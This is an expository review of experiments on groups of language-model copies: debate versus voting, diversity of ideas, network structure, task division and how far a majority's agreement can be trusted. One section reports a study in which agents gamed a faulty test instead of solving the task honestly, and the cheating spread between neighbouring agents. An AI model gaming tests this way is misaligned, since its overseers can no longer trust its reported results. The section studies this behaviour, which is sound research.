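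The mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's argument "fundamentally flawed" in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. The main objection is that the result follows largely from the assumptions. With a large enough pool, the team of "best performers" consists of copies of one solver, while the random team is large enough to include all the methods it needs. The theorem therefore compares one method with a full set of methods, and is little help to a manager choosing between able people who differ somewhat and less able people who differ more. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also criticizes the use of copies and random selection, and shows that the result can fail without such assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's computer models, found that the models give no reliable evidence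 of when diversity beats ability.

The theorem is unrealistic for people because it involves a team of clones, but such teams are normal for language models. In the three-choice plant, planners who change one thing at a time all stop at plan 111 once they reach it, so a tenth planner of the same kind adds nothing. A planner who can change two things at once moves on to the best plan. Copies of a language model vary more than Hong and Page's solvers, because a model's output is partly random and two copies may take different routes. Whether those routes amount to different methods depends on the problem.

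Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested two ways to make copies differ, using 23 open models. Spreading the copies over a range of temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, made no measurable difference. Giving them personas lowered accuracy. Compared with a discussion among copies without personas, the drop was 4.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 7.3 on common-sense questions with three nearly identical personas, and 2.7 and 4.4 points with the most varied sets of three. Variety therefore offset only part of the harm from playing a role. More capable models lost less accuracy, so the drop may be a weakness of small models.

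### Discussion against separate answers

In a debate between copies, each copy answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and revises its own. After a few rounds, the copies vote. Debate often beats a single answer, but it uses many more attempts. A fair test compares it with copies that make the same number of attempts without seeing each other's work.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier proof by Choi and colleagues to explain why the discussion itself may add nothing. In a simple example, a copy's belief is a tally of five marks, three of them for the right answer, so it gives that answer 60% of the time. It then reads ten answers from identical copies and adds a mark for each. On average six of the ten are right, so the tally becomes 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular debate may go well or badly, but on average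 the copy is no more likely to be right. Voting does help in this example. If 11 such copies answer independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time without any discussion.

The proof assumes that a copy gives every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it. This assumption should fail, and discussion should help, when a correct solution is easy to recognise, as in the letters-to-numbers puzzles. Zhu and colleagues beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions by starting with more varied answers and training models to state and use realistic confidence levels.

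Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested ordinary debate among ten copies of one model over three rounds. They compared it with a setup in which each of the ten copies revised its own answer without seeing the others', and with another in which each copy read solutions to unrelated problems. All the teams voted at the end. The table gives the percentage of questions each team got right and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per question.

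| Model and questions | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated solutions | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
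| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate never beat revising alone and always used more than twice as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. The Ministral result on mathematics is the most extreme, because copies that had the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading the others' work, compared with 7% to 21% in the other five cases.

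Teams also discarded right answers. On academic subjects, at least one Ministral copy had the right answer on 81% of the questions, but the team chose it on only 62%. The 81% figure overstates what the team knew, since the questions had four options and ten copies guessing at random would include the right one 94% of the time. The design may also have made debate less effective, because each copy saw only about the first 140 tokens of the others' explanations, which may have left out the step that would have convinced it.

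Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three copies of one model with a vote over nine separate answers. The figures are the average percentage of questions answered correctly across the 23 models, with 100 questions of each kind.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Nine separate answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
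| Academic subjects | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. During debate, answers changed from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong, but voting on separate answers helped at least as much. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

Debate still did not generally beat voting when teams mixed different models. In 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. Debate won only 83 of 320 comparisons. Teams of four models were about equally accurate with either method. When a second copy of the weakest member was added as a fifth, debate had a clear lead of 2.8 points on academic subjects. Mixing could still be useful for voting. On knowledge questions, some teams of weaker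 models beat their best member by more than ten points, and did so more often by voting than by debating. Overall, a team's accuracy followed its members' ability rather than the number of model families they came from.

These results mostly concern small open models. Bertalanič and Fortuna's models had seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and most of Ferreira and colleagues' had fewer than 40 billion. Larger models may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Ji's panel used a stronger model and beat a single judge on some sets of claims but not others. The single judge was a different model, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of debate.

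Newer models do gain something from separate answers. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, asked a model 200 difficult questions and varied which answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 it could read first. The model was right 46.5% of the time with no answers to read, 55.3% with one, 58.7% with one answer repeated three times, and 62.0% with all three models' answers. More than half of the gain came from reading one good answer. Repetition alone added about 3 points, so a study that compares three answers with one would overstate the value of different answers. The three models answered separately, so the experiment did not test whether discussion would have improved their answers.

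### Attention and memory

A copy does not get tired or bored, but it can read only a limited amount of text at once. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, the transcript sometimes grew until it left no room for a reply. With seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of final replies to three kinds of question were empty, and the scoring counted them as wrong. In one comparison, debate scored 1.8 points lower than separate answers, but nearly all of that difference disappeared when the researchers allowed more text. The overloaded hub of the 1950s has a close equivalent among copies. A developer can sometimes fix the overload by changing a setting, but every extra message still costs money to read.

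Copies and people differ more in memory. Burgess's groups improved with practice, and the groups in Almaatouq and colleagues' estimation game learned whom to follow. A new copy has no record of earlier work unless a developer puts it in the instructions. Access to earlier work can matter even within a single discussion. On one of Ji's sets of claims, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when its members could see the full record of the previous round and 78.8% when they could not.

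Copies of one model also have less reason to learn which others to follow, because copies given the same instructions and text are equally good on average. That changes if each copy reads a different document. A developer can also give one copy's notes to a thousand others at once, while no human group can share experience that way. Mistakes in the notes spread too, as they do with a shared store of answers.

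### Private interests

Wei Dai replied to John Wentworth that copies of one person would avoid the conflicts of interest that trouble companies. Dai based this view on economic theories of the firm, which try to explain why people work in large hierarchies when they could contract with one another directly, and why monopolies do harm. According to Dai, these theories depend on participants having different interests, and most of the inefficiencies they describe would disappear if everyone had the same interests.

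Wentworth, who had studied the same field, thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, which means finding out who or what contributed to a result. Economists usually treat this as a question of incentives, but Wentworth argued that it is at least as much a question of information. Prices help people use resources well even when they all share one goal. For example, if two departments of a plant want the same machine on Tuesday, what each would pay shows where the machine is more useful, and neither has to explain its whole schedule.

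Dai replied that people in real organisations have a reason to exaggerate their contributions, and asked how experience with such organisations could show that credit would still be a problem without that motive. Wentworth cited his own experience in start-ups of about 20 people. Most colleagues there had seemed to want the same thing and had not tried to claim undue credit, yet coordination problems were common.

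Another participant described housemates who spent hours each week negotiating rules about the risk of catching COVID-19. They then agreed to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Although they trusted each other to report honestly, the charge saved a great deal of negotiation because each person could see how much a risk would affect the others.

Dai accepted the point but noted that people with conflicting interests would distort such prices too. Dai also asked why detailed, laborious work should be a serious obstacle in HCH, where labour is practically unlimited. A related suggestion was that most of the copies could work on incentives and checking. Wentworth answered that designing such systems seemed about as hard as the alignment problem itself.

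The debate experiments give Wentworth some support. No copy of Ministral stood to gain from another's failure, yet the team still abandoned correct answers, probably because the copies couldn't judge each other's reasoning. That is a different problem from assigning credit, and a more capable model might not have it. Dai's premise also requires more than identical copies, because a language model's aims depend partly on its instructions. If a developer tells one copy to maximise production and another to minimise maintenance costs, the copies will have the same conflict as the two managers whose plant never settled.

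## Experiments placing copies of a model on networks

In most debates between copies of a model, every copy reads every other, so these experiments can't test whether a different network would work better. A few recent experiments vary who can read whom. The most direct one repeats Wildcat Wells, the oil-drilling game in which people earned more on networks with shorter paths.

### Sixteen copies drill for oil

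He and colleagues placed 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the eight networks that Mason and Watts had used. In each of 15 rounds, every copy received a list of the points that it and its three neighbours had drilled, with their scores, and replied with its next point. The prompt described the copy as one agent in a network and instructed it to maximise its own total score. He and colleagues used the same 60 maps, at three levels of difficulty, on every network, so easier maps could not explain a difference between networks.

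Of the copies' 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were the exact centre of the map. The centre is a reasonable first guess for someone drilling alone, but when all 16 copies choose it, the first round yields only one score. Different starting points would have given the group 16 scores, with four available to each copy. People spread out without being told to, and their first choices averaged 43 cells apart.

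In a second version, an extra sentence in the first prompt told each copy to choose its first point at random. This raised average earnings by 9.44 points per choice on the 100-point scale. The network mattered much less, as earnings differed by under 3 points between the networks with the shortest and longest average paths.

The table compares both versions with two Bayesian search programs that received the same information. Both programs use the scores seen so far to estimate a smooth map and the uncertainty in each part of it. One then drills where the expected improvement is largest, and the other where an optimistic estimate of the score is highest.

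| Player | Change in earnings per extra tie in the average path | p-value | Games in which someone scored at least 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, default start | −0.41 | 0.62 | 25% to 54% |
| Copies, random start | −1.37 | 0.003 | 62% to 76% |
| Bayesian, expected improvement | −1.26 | 0.005 | 91% to 99% |
| Bayesian, optimistic estimate | −0.99 | 0.026 | 91% to 99% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three levels of difficulty. With random starts, shorter paths helped the copies, as they had helped people. The human slope was steeper, at −4.65, but people played on different maps, so only the directions of the two slopes can be compared.

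He and colleagues conclude that the shared start partly explains why the network made no clear difference by default. This is plausible because a neighbour who drilled at the same point has nothing new to report. But the p-values of 0.62 and 0.003 make the evidence look stronger than it is. The two slopes differ by 0.96 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference if the two sets of games are treated as independent, so the gap could be due to chance.

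The benefit of short paths was also temporary. Groups with short paths found good wells sooner, but by the last round path length had no detectable effect on earnings for the copies or the Bayesian programs. Lazer and Friedman's simulation would predict that long paths help more on the hardest maps, but there was no sign of this. Every player had three ties in all eight networks, so the experiment did not compare a sparse network with a fully connected one, where the danger of copying should be greatest.

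### Who copies, and how much

After the first round, 77% of the default copies' choices and 86% of the random-start copies' choices were within three cells of a point that a neighbour had just drilled, compared with 54% for people and about 75% for the Bayesian programs. By the last round, the copies were on average two or three cells apart, compared with ten for people. Mason and Watts thought that people did well on fast networks because they copied imperfectly and so kept some variety. The random-start copies lost nearly all their variety but still benefited from short paths, which suggests that a small benefit early in the game does not require as much variety as people kept.

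The Bayesian programs converged as tightly as the copies of the language model but found the highest-scoring point on the map far more often, so heavy imitation alone does not explain the copies' weaker results. He and colleagues argue that the language model follows neighbours' positions without giving enough weight to their scores. Players who imitated more earned more in every kind of group, but the correlation between imitation and earnings was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian programs, 0.69 for people, 0.42 for the random-start copies and 0.25 for the default copies.

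These correlations are hard to interpret because success can cause copying as well as result from it. A Bayesian program that finds the 100-point well never leaves it. Once its neighbours join it, they all count as copying while earning the maximum score.

The copies had to choose from the prompt alone and could not run code. An agent with programming tools might fit its own map of the scores and search much as the Bayesian programs do. The experiment also used only one model, one basic prompt and one kind of problem, so the habit of starting in the centre may not carry over to other models. The risk of copies making the same first move probably carries over, since identical copies with the same information have no reason to choose differently. Varying the copies' temperature made no measurable difference in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, but a plain instruction to randomise did in this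 experiment.

Some problems require a group to combine separate discoveries, as in the virus-remedy game where students in separate pairs beat fully connected groups. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a video game about combining elements to make new ones. Groups whose ties changed over time did better than fully connected groups, which agrees with the human result. The models are now more than two years old, but the advantage of pursuing several lines of discovery comes as much from the game's structure as from the players.

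### Variety in research ideas

A group writing research proposals has no score to guide it, and its members may settle on an obvious idea too early. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this mainly with groups of three copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each group discussed a machine-learning topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. For each arrangement, they ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics and measured how much the 50 proposals on a topic differed.

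The main measure, the Vendi score, is an effective number of distinct ideas. A program first rates the similarity of every pair of proposals, with 1 for identical content and 0 for unrelated content. It puts the ratings in an n × n table, divides them by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score ranges from 1, when all fifty proposals are identical, to 50, when all are unrelated. If 25 proposals share one idea and the other 25 share an unrelated one, the two non-zero eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is 2. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the score agreed with their majority view 87% of the time.

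The scores measure how much proposals differ between groups that had no contact with each other. A low score means that separate groups kept arriving at similar ideas, which is slightly different from members of one group becoming more alike.

In one arrangement, each copy began by drafting its ideas without seeing the others'. In another, the copies took turns speaking and could all read the whole conversation. The table gives the average scores for these two arrangements and for a standard discussion.

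| Model and roles | Standard discussion | Full view, speaking in turn | Blind first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.1 as experts from different fields | 1.66 | 2.82 | 2.53 |

These figures give weak support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that dense communication speeds up premature convergence and that blind drafts and subgroups preserve variety. Compared with the standard discussion, the blind draft helped GPT-5.1, but full view helped it more. For DeepSeek-V3, the blind draft gave the least varied proposals of the three conditions. When the DeepSeek copies played first-year students instead of senior researchers, full view and the blind draft scored about the same, 2.24 and 2.20.

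The groups that wrote blind drafts had the most varied ideas at the start of the discussion. This advantage may have disappeared later because the copies read one another's drafts and had to agree on a single proposal. A manager who wants variety could instead keep all the first drafts.

In the subgroup arrangement, the program randomly divided the copies into small groups each round, and a copy saw only messages from groups it had belonged to. A leader then read the most recent rounds and wrote the proposal. Variety rose partway through these discussions. A language model rated each message, and by its ratings the copies criticised one another more often in the second half than copies in the other arrangements did. These results resemble the benefit of semi-isolated groups in Fang and colleagues' simulation, but more criticism does not necessarily produce better proposals.

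Putting one copy in charge had a larger effect than the blind draft. When a copy playing a senior expert assigned topics to two collaborators, the score was 2.29, compared with 3.09 for senior researchers without a leader. The gap was similar at lower and higher temperatures. In one session on neuroscience, the leader assigned one collaborator the applications of brain imaging and the other its limitations and ethics. Neither proposed another direction, and the final title combined the leader's themes. A parent that divides a question can narrow the search in the same way before work starts.

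However, the comparison depends on how the proposals are grouped. When all 20 topics were pooled, groups with a leader scored 6.93 and those without scored 5.57, the reverse of the order within topics. The score within each topic is a better measure of whether groups repeat themselves, because the pooled score also counts differences between topics, but the reversal is a reason for caution.

Increasing the group from three copies to seven added little variety, raising the average score from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues also divide each score by the number of copies and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47 per copy. That calculation exaggerates the decline, because each session produces one proposal however many copies take part, so there is no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to group size. Replacing three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with three different models had a larger effect,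 raising the score from 2.76 to 3.40 among groups playing students.

The evidence on the density of ties is mixed, even for language models. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen and others in which moderately sparse networks of language models did best, and another by Qian and others in which irregular networks outperformed regular ones.

### Opinions that converge without contact

Copies can also become more alike without reading each other's work, so a fall in variety is not always due to the network. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by running every group of 25 copies twice, once with the copies reading their neighbours' arguments and once with each copy seeing only its own previous reply.

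The copies discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. Each copy played a role, such as a nurse or a factory worker, and started with an assigned opinion, with equal numbers on each side. A different model rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. The measure of variety was the variance of these ratings, which is zero when all the copies agree.

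In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance than the same copies working alone. The solo copies also lost 44% of their variance, almost all of it between the first and second rounds. Part of that early drop may come from the prompts, because only the first one told copies to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. The groups received the same prompts, so this difference between prompts cannot explain why they lost more variance than the solo copies.

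| Network of 25 | Average ties per copy | Loss of variance | Runs in which one side disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6.0 | 70% | 12 of 36 |
| Two loosely linked communities | 6.4 to 7.1 | 82% | 20 of 36 |
| Fully connected | 24 | 86% | 21 of 36 |

In half of the runs, every copy that still held an opinion ended on the same side, often at the extreme. The groups started out evenly balanced, so averaging their views, as people sometimes do to reach a compromise, would have left them near the middle.

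The only clear difference between networks was that the fully connected groups kept less variance than the small-world ones (p = 0.022). This difference was not significant when Fadel and colleagues used the opinions the copies stated themselves (p = 0.11). The fully connected copies also had four times as many ties, so the number of ties could explain the difference rather than their arrangement. The groups with two communities lost almost as much variance as the fully connected ones despite having far fewer ties, so the number of ties may not be the whole explanation. But the experiment used only three examples of each sparse network, which is too few to separate the effects of different features.

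Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of using prompts to slow the convergence. The most successful method removed names from the arguments, grouped them by side and brought back arguments from a side that had nearly vanished. A copy's opinion changed only if it moved in the same direction regardless of which side's arguments the copy read first. Copies whose opinions had stopped changing also had to consider a case for the opposite view. This method doubled the final variance, from 0.113 to 0.226, but in most runs variance still fell by at least half within ten rounds.

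More than 60% of the groups' total loss of variance had occurred by the second round. An overseer who wants 25 separate judgements would therefore need to collect them before the copies read one another. The topics had no correct answers, and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a group of stronger models would lose.

Fast convergence is useful when the task is only to agree. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) measured how long populations of model copies took to agree on one of two words.

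With three of the four models tested, fully connected populations agreed fastest, and networks in which every copy had the same number of ties took longest. Adding ties to the slower networks brought them closer to the speed of full connection. The fourth model, Llama, did not follow this pattern on eight word pairs, and on three of these the order was completely reversed. The general pattern matches Judd and colleagues' consensus game, in which long-distance ties helped people agree on a colour sooner, but the Llama results show that the same network can affect different models differently.

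### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

A network can also spread a solution that scores well but breaks the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

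The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The record did not show whether a submission had been accepted.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

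The planted cheater cannot have started all of the cheating. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so the 11% that cheated were about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted cheater's code. Many of the others probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

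The gap between 44% and 2% may also overstate the effect of contact if it includes the second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Two smaller experiments give more direct evidence, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In one, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's unlabeled cheat, and in the other, 4 of 68 cheated when the record was empty.

Cheating spread somewhat further when ties were random than when neighbours were also tied to each other (34% against 26%). One would expect this, since random ties reach new parts of a network sooner, but the experiment had too few networks to test the difference reliably. Rahwan and colleagues' participants similarly copied correct answers without learning to reason, and shorter paths helped those answers spread. Both people and copies can pass on a solution without understanding it or approving of how a neighbour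 found it.

Removing ties between siblings would block this kind of copying but also the warnings. The choice of model mattered more than the network shape. When Vaid showed a teammate's accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

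## Experiments in which copies of a model divide a task

In the network experiments with language models, each copy usually worked on the whole problem. Developers often want copies to divide a long job, such as a financial report that draws on dozens of documents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to organise such work.

### One agent and four kinds of group

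The study set a single agent against four kinds of group, normally built from three copies of the same model:

- Independent: the agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: an extra agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among the three, reads their results and can give them more work for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: the agents read one another's work over three rounds of debate and try to agree.
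- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other a limited number of messages.

Kim and colleagues ran nine models in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet from 3.7 to 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change in that score for two kinds of group.

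| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in the video game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

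Centralised groups had the largest gain, raising the financial score from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent groups had the largest drop, lowering the planning score from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralised groups did best on the web and office tasks, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. The command-line and software results are less reliable because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues intended every arrangement to have the same computing budget, but their settings and results suggest that the groups had more. A single agent could take ten steps, a decentralised group 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps per round) and a centralised group up to 45, not counting the orchestrator's steps. Single agents also achieved about three times as much success per token as centralised groups. Since the two succeeded almost equally often overall, the centralised groups must have used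 about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial research may therefore come from extra computation. A small total budget is less likely to explain the losses on planning.

### Why planning suffered

To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory. Kim and colleagues argue that messages about such artificial sub-tasks used up capacity that the agents needed for reasoning. In longer plans, each step also changes the materials available for the next, so an agent that plans a later step separately may be working from an outdated inventory.

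The orchestrator could have avoided much of this loss by giving the whole job to one agent. In Guetzkow and Simon's terms, these groups were poor at getting organised. The independent groups had no step for choosing among their three outputs, so their 70% loss is weak evidence against separate attempts followed by a vote or a check.

In financial research, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same kinds of sources one at a time and covered less material. Revenue, costs and market conditions can largely be analysed separately, so the division suited the question.

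This result only partly resembles those of the 1950s. Like the truck problem, financial research has parts that different workers can handle separately. But in Marvin Shaw's tally, centralised networks did worse on harder tasks. The orchestrator probably had an advantage over the hub of a wheel because it handed out work instead of collecting raw facts, and because it had only three reports to read, so it was less exposed to saturation. The Minecraft task has no real counterpart in the early experiments, where each person held a fact that the others lacked. Every agent in the Minecraft task could see what it needed, so the group had little to pool.

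A general measure of complexity did not predict these results. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and gave financial research 0.407 and planning 0.419, although groups had opposite effects on the two. They concluded that dependence between steps mattered more. The score is also somewhat circular, because it is partly based on how much groups had harmed performance.

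### Contact between siblings

The centralised group is a tree one level deep, and the hybrid adds ties between siblings. Across all six benchmarks, hybrid groups succeeded 45.2% of the time and centralised groups 46.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hybrid groups took 44 turns on average, compared with 28 for centralised groups.

The results varied by task, with hybrids doing better on planning (34.6% against 28.2%) and slightly worse on financial research (60.4% against 63.1%). This is consistent with contact between sibling agents helping more when their parts of the task depend on each other, but two benchmarks are not enough to establish that. A single agent also did better than both kinds of group on planning.

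In a smaller test on web research, the centralised groups mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, scores were two to five points higher when the strong model was used for the workers that searched and the weak one for the orchestrator than when the roles were reversed. A capable orchestrator may be less useful than capable workers on such a task, though the differences are small for a test of 100 questions.

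### Error amplification and the 45% level

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time. Independent groups failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised groups failed 53.7% of the time.

The larger figures come from an analysis of tokens in the records of the agents' work. They are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures between agents caused. The figure for independent groups is hard to interpret because those agents never coordinated, and the study's own error classification found no coordination failures among them.

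The types of error give clearer evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent groups and 8.3% in centralised ones. The rates for contradictions were 16.8% and 9.1%. An orchestrator can notice such problems because it reads several reports together instead of merely joining them.

The study also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. The software benchmark fits this pattern: single agents scored 52.2%, and every kind of group did worse. There were exceptions both above and below 45%. Decentralised groups improved on a single agent's 62.9% at office work, and an orchestrator made results worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored only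 34.4%.

The 45% level comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. To find the point where extra agents stop helping, Kim and colleagues divided the estimated effect of the number of agents (0.040) by the rate at which that effect shrinks as single-agent scores rise (0.236). This puts the level 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exact, the level could be from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

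Kim and colleagues call this ceiling their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004 from a test that accounts for having only six benchmarks. But that p-value is for a different term in the regression, which shows that scores are generally higher where single agents do well. The same test gives a p-value of 0.105 for the term that represents the ceiling. The ceiling is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

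The full regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fit (R² = 0.373). A simpler version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

The full version picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations. For three newer models tested on web research (GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0), it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best. The three models' results are still compatible with a ceiling, because the best group added 14 points to the Gemini models' single-agent scores of 36% and 34% but only three points to GPT-5.2's 45%.

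### Agreement on different networks

Kim and colleagues changed the agents' roles and the number of rounds as well as the ties between agents. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) varied the network more directly in one part of its test suite, MAFBench. Groups of 4 to 100 agents worked on coordination problems from an existing benchmark, AgentsNet. Agents could exchange messages only with their neighbours, and the networks ranged from chains and hierarchies to small-world and fully connected networks.

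Only fully connected groups consistently reached consensus on a single value, and they took three rounds regardless of size. A fully connected group of 100 agents used 2.6 million tokens, while a small-world network of the same size used 10.7 million over 15 rounds without reaching consensus. Sparse networks did much better at the colouring problem, where a small-world network of 100 agents scored 0.98 out of 1.

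Distance alone does not explain why sparse networks failed to agree. If the two most distant agents were D ties apart, the group had 2D + 1 rounds, enough for information to cross the network and return. Even a chain would have reached consensus in that time if each agent had a name and always passed on the value held by the agent whose name came first alphabetically. As in Leavitt's experiment, every network allowed a solution, but many groups did not work out how to organise themselves to reach it.

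In leader election, where a group must end up with exactly one leader, fully connected groups succeeded only when they were very small. Every member of such a network has the same position, which was also a difficulty for Guetzkow and Simon's fully connected groups. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once. They scored consensus as all or nothing, so one dissenter among 100 agents could cause a group to be scored as a failure.

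### A chain and a tree of fifteen

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how far to trust an answer that most of a group supports. Their groups combined four small open models with five styles of prompt, so the members were not all copies of one model. Every member answered the same question, and the most common answer became the group's answer.

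The tree had 15 agents. Eight answered alone, four each read two of those answers before giving their own, two read the answers of those four, and one at the top read those two agents' answers. In the chain, each agent read all the earlier answers.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Correlation between agents' results, compared with no contact | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 62.4% | – | 18.0 |
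| Full exchange | 65.0% | +0.12 | 14.6 |
| Chain | 63.8% | +0.18 | 19.5 |
| One hub reads all the others | 63.0% | +0.01 | 17.6 |
| Binary tree | 61.8% | +0.07 | 14.8 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the share of agents behind an answer and how often answers with that share are right. The chain had the largest calibration error and the greatest increase in correlation. On questions about popular misconceptions, large majorities in the chain were right less often than their size suggested. On school mathematics, majorities among agents that had no contact were right more often than their size suggested. The agents' wrong answers were scattered, so even a modest majority was usually right. An overseer who sees that 12 of 15 agents agree therefore needs to know whether they had read one another's answers.

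The tree's accuracy shows little about decomposition. No agent received a sub-question, and the agent at the top cast only one of the 15 votes, with eight cast by agents that had read nothing. The difference in accuracy between the tree and the groups without contact is also small enough to be chance.

On the questions about misconceptions, 32% of the agents that were right alone were wrong in the chain. In the hub arrangement, where every agent except the hub again answered alone, the figure was 23%. Most of the changes in the chain could therefore come from asking a model the same question twice, rather than from contact between agents.

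### Dividing a problem along its constraints

Zhou and colleagues divided the problems using tree decomposition, the method used to define treewidth. In their example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are both free in the morning at one office and in the afternoon at another, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. If an agent first books Charlie for the afternoon, Alice has no time left to meet Bob.

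The two meetings can be separate sub-problems, neither of which needs the other guest's availability, as long as both use the same timetable for Alice. Alice can meet Bob only in the afternoon, which leaves only the morning for Charlie. If the agent started with Charlie, it would have to report both possible times instead of choosing one.

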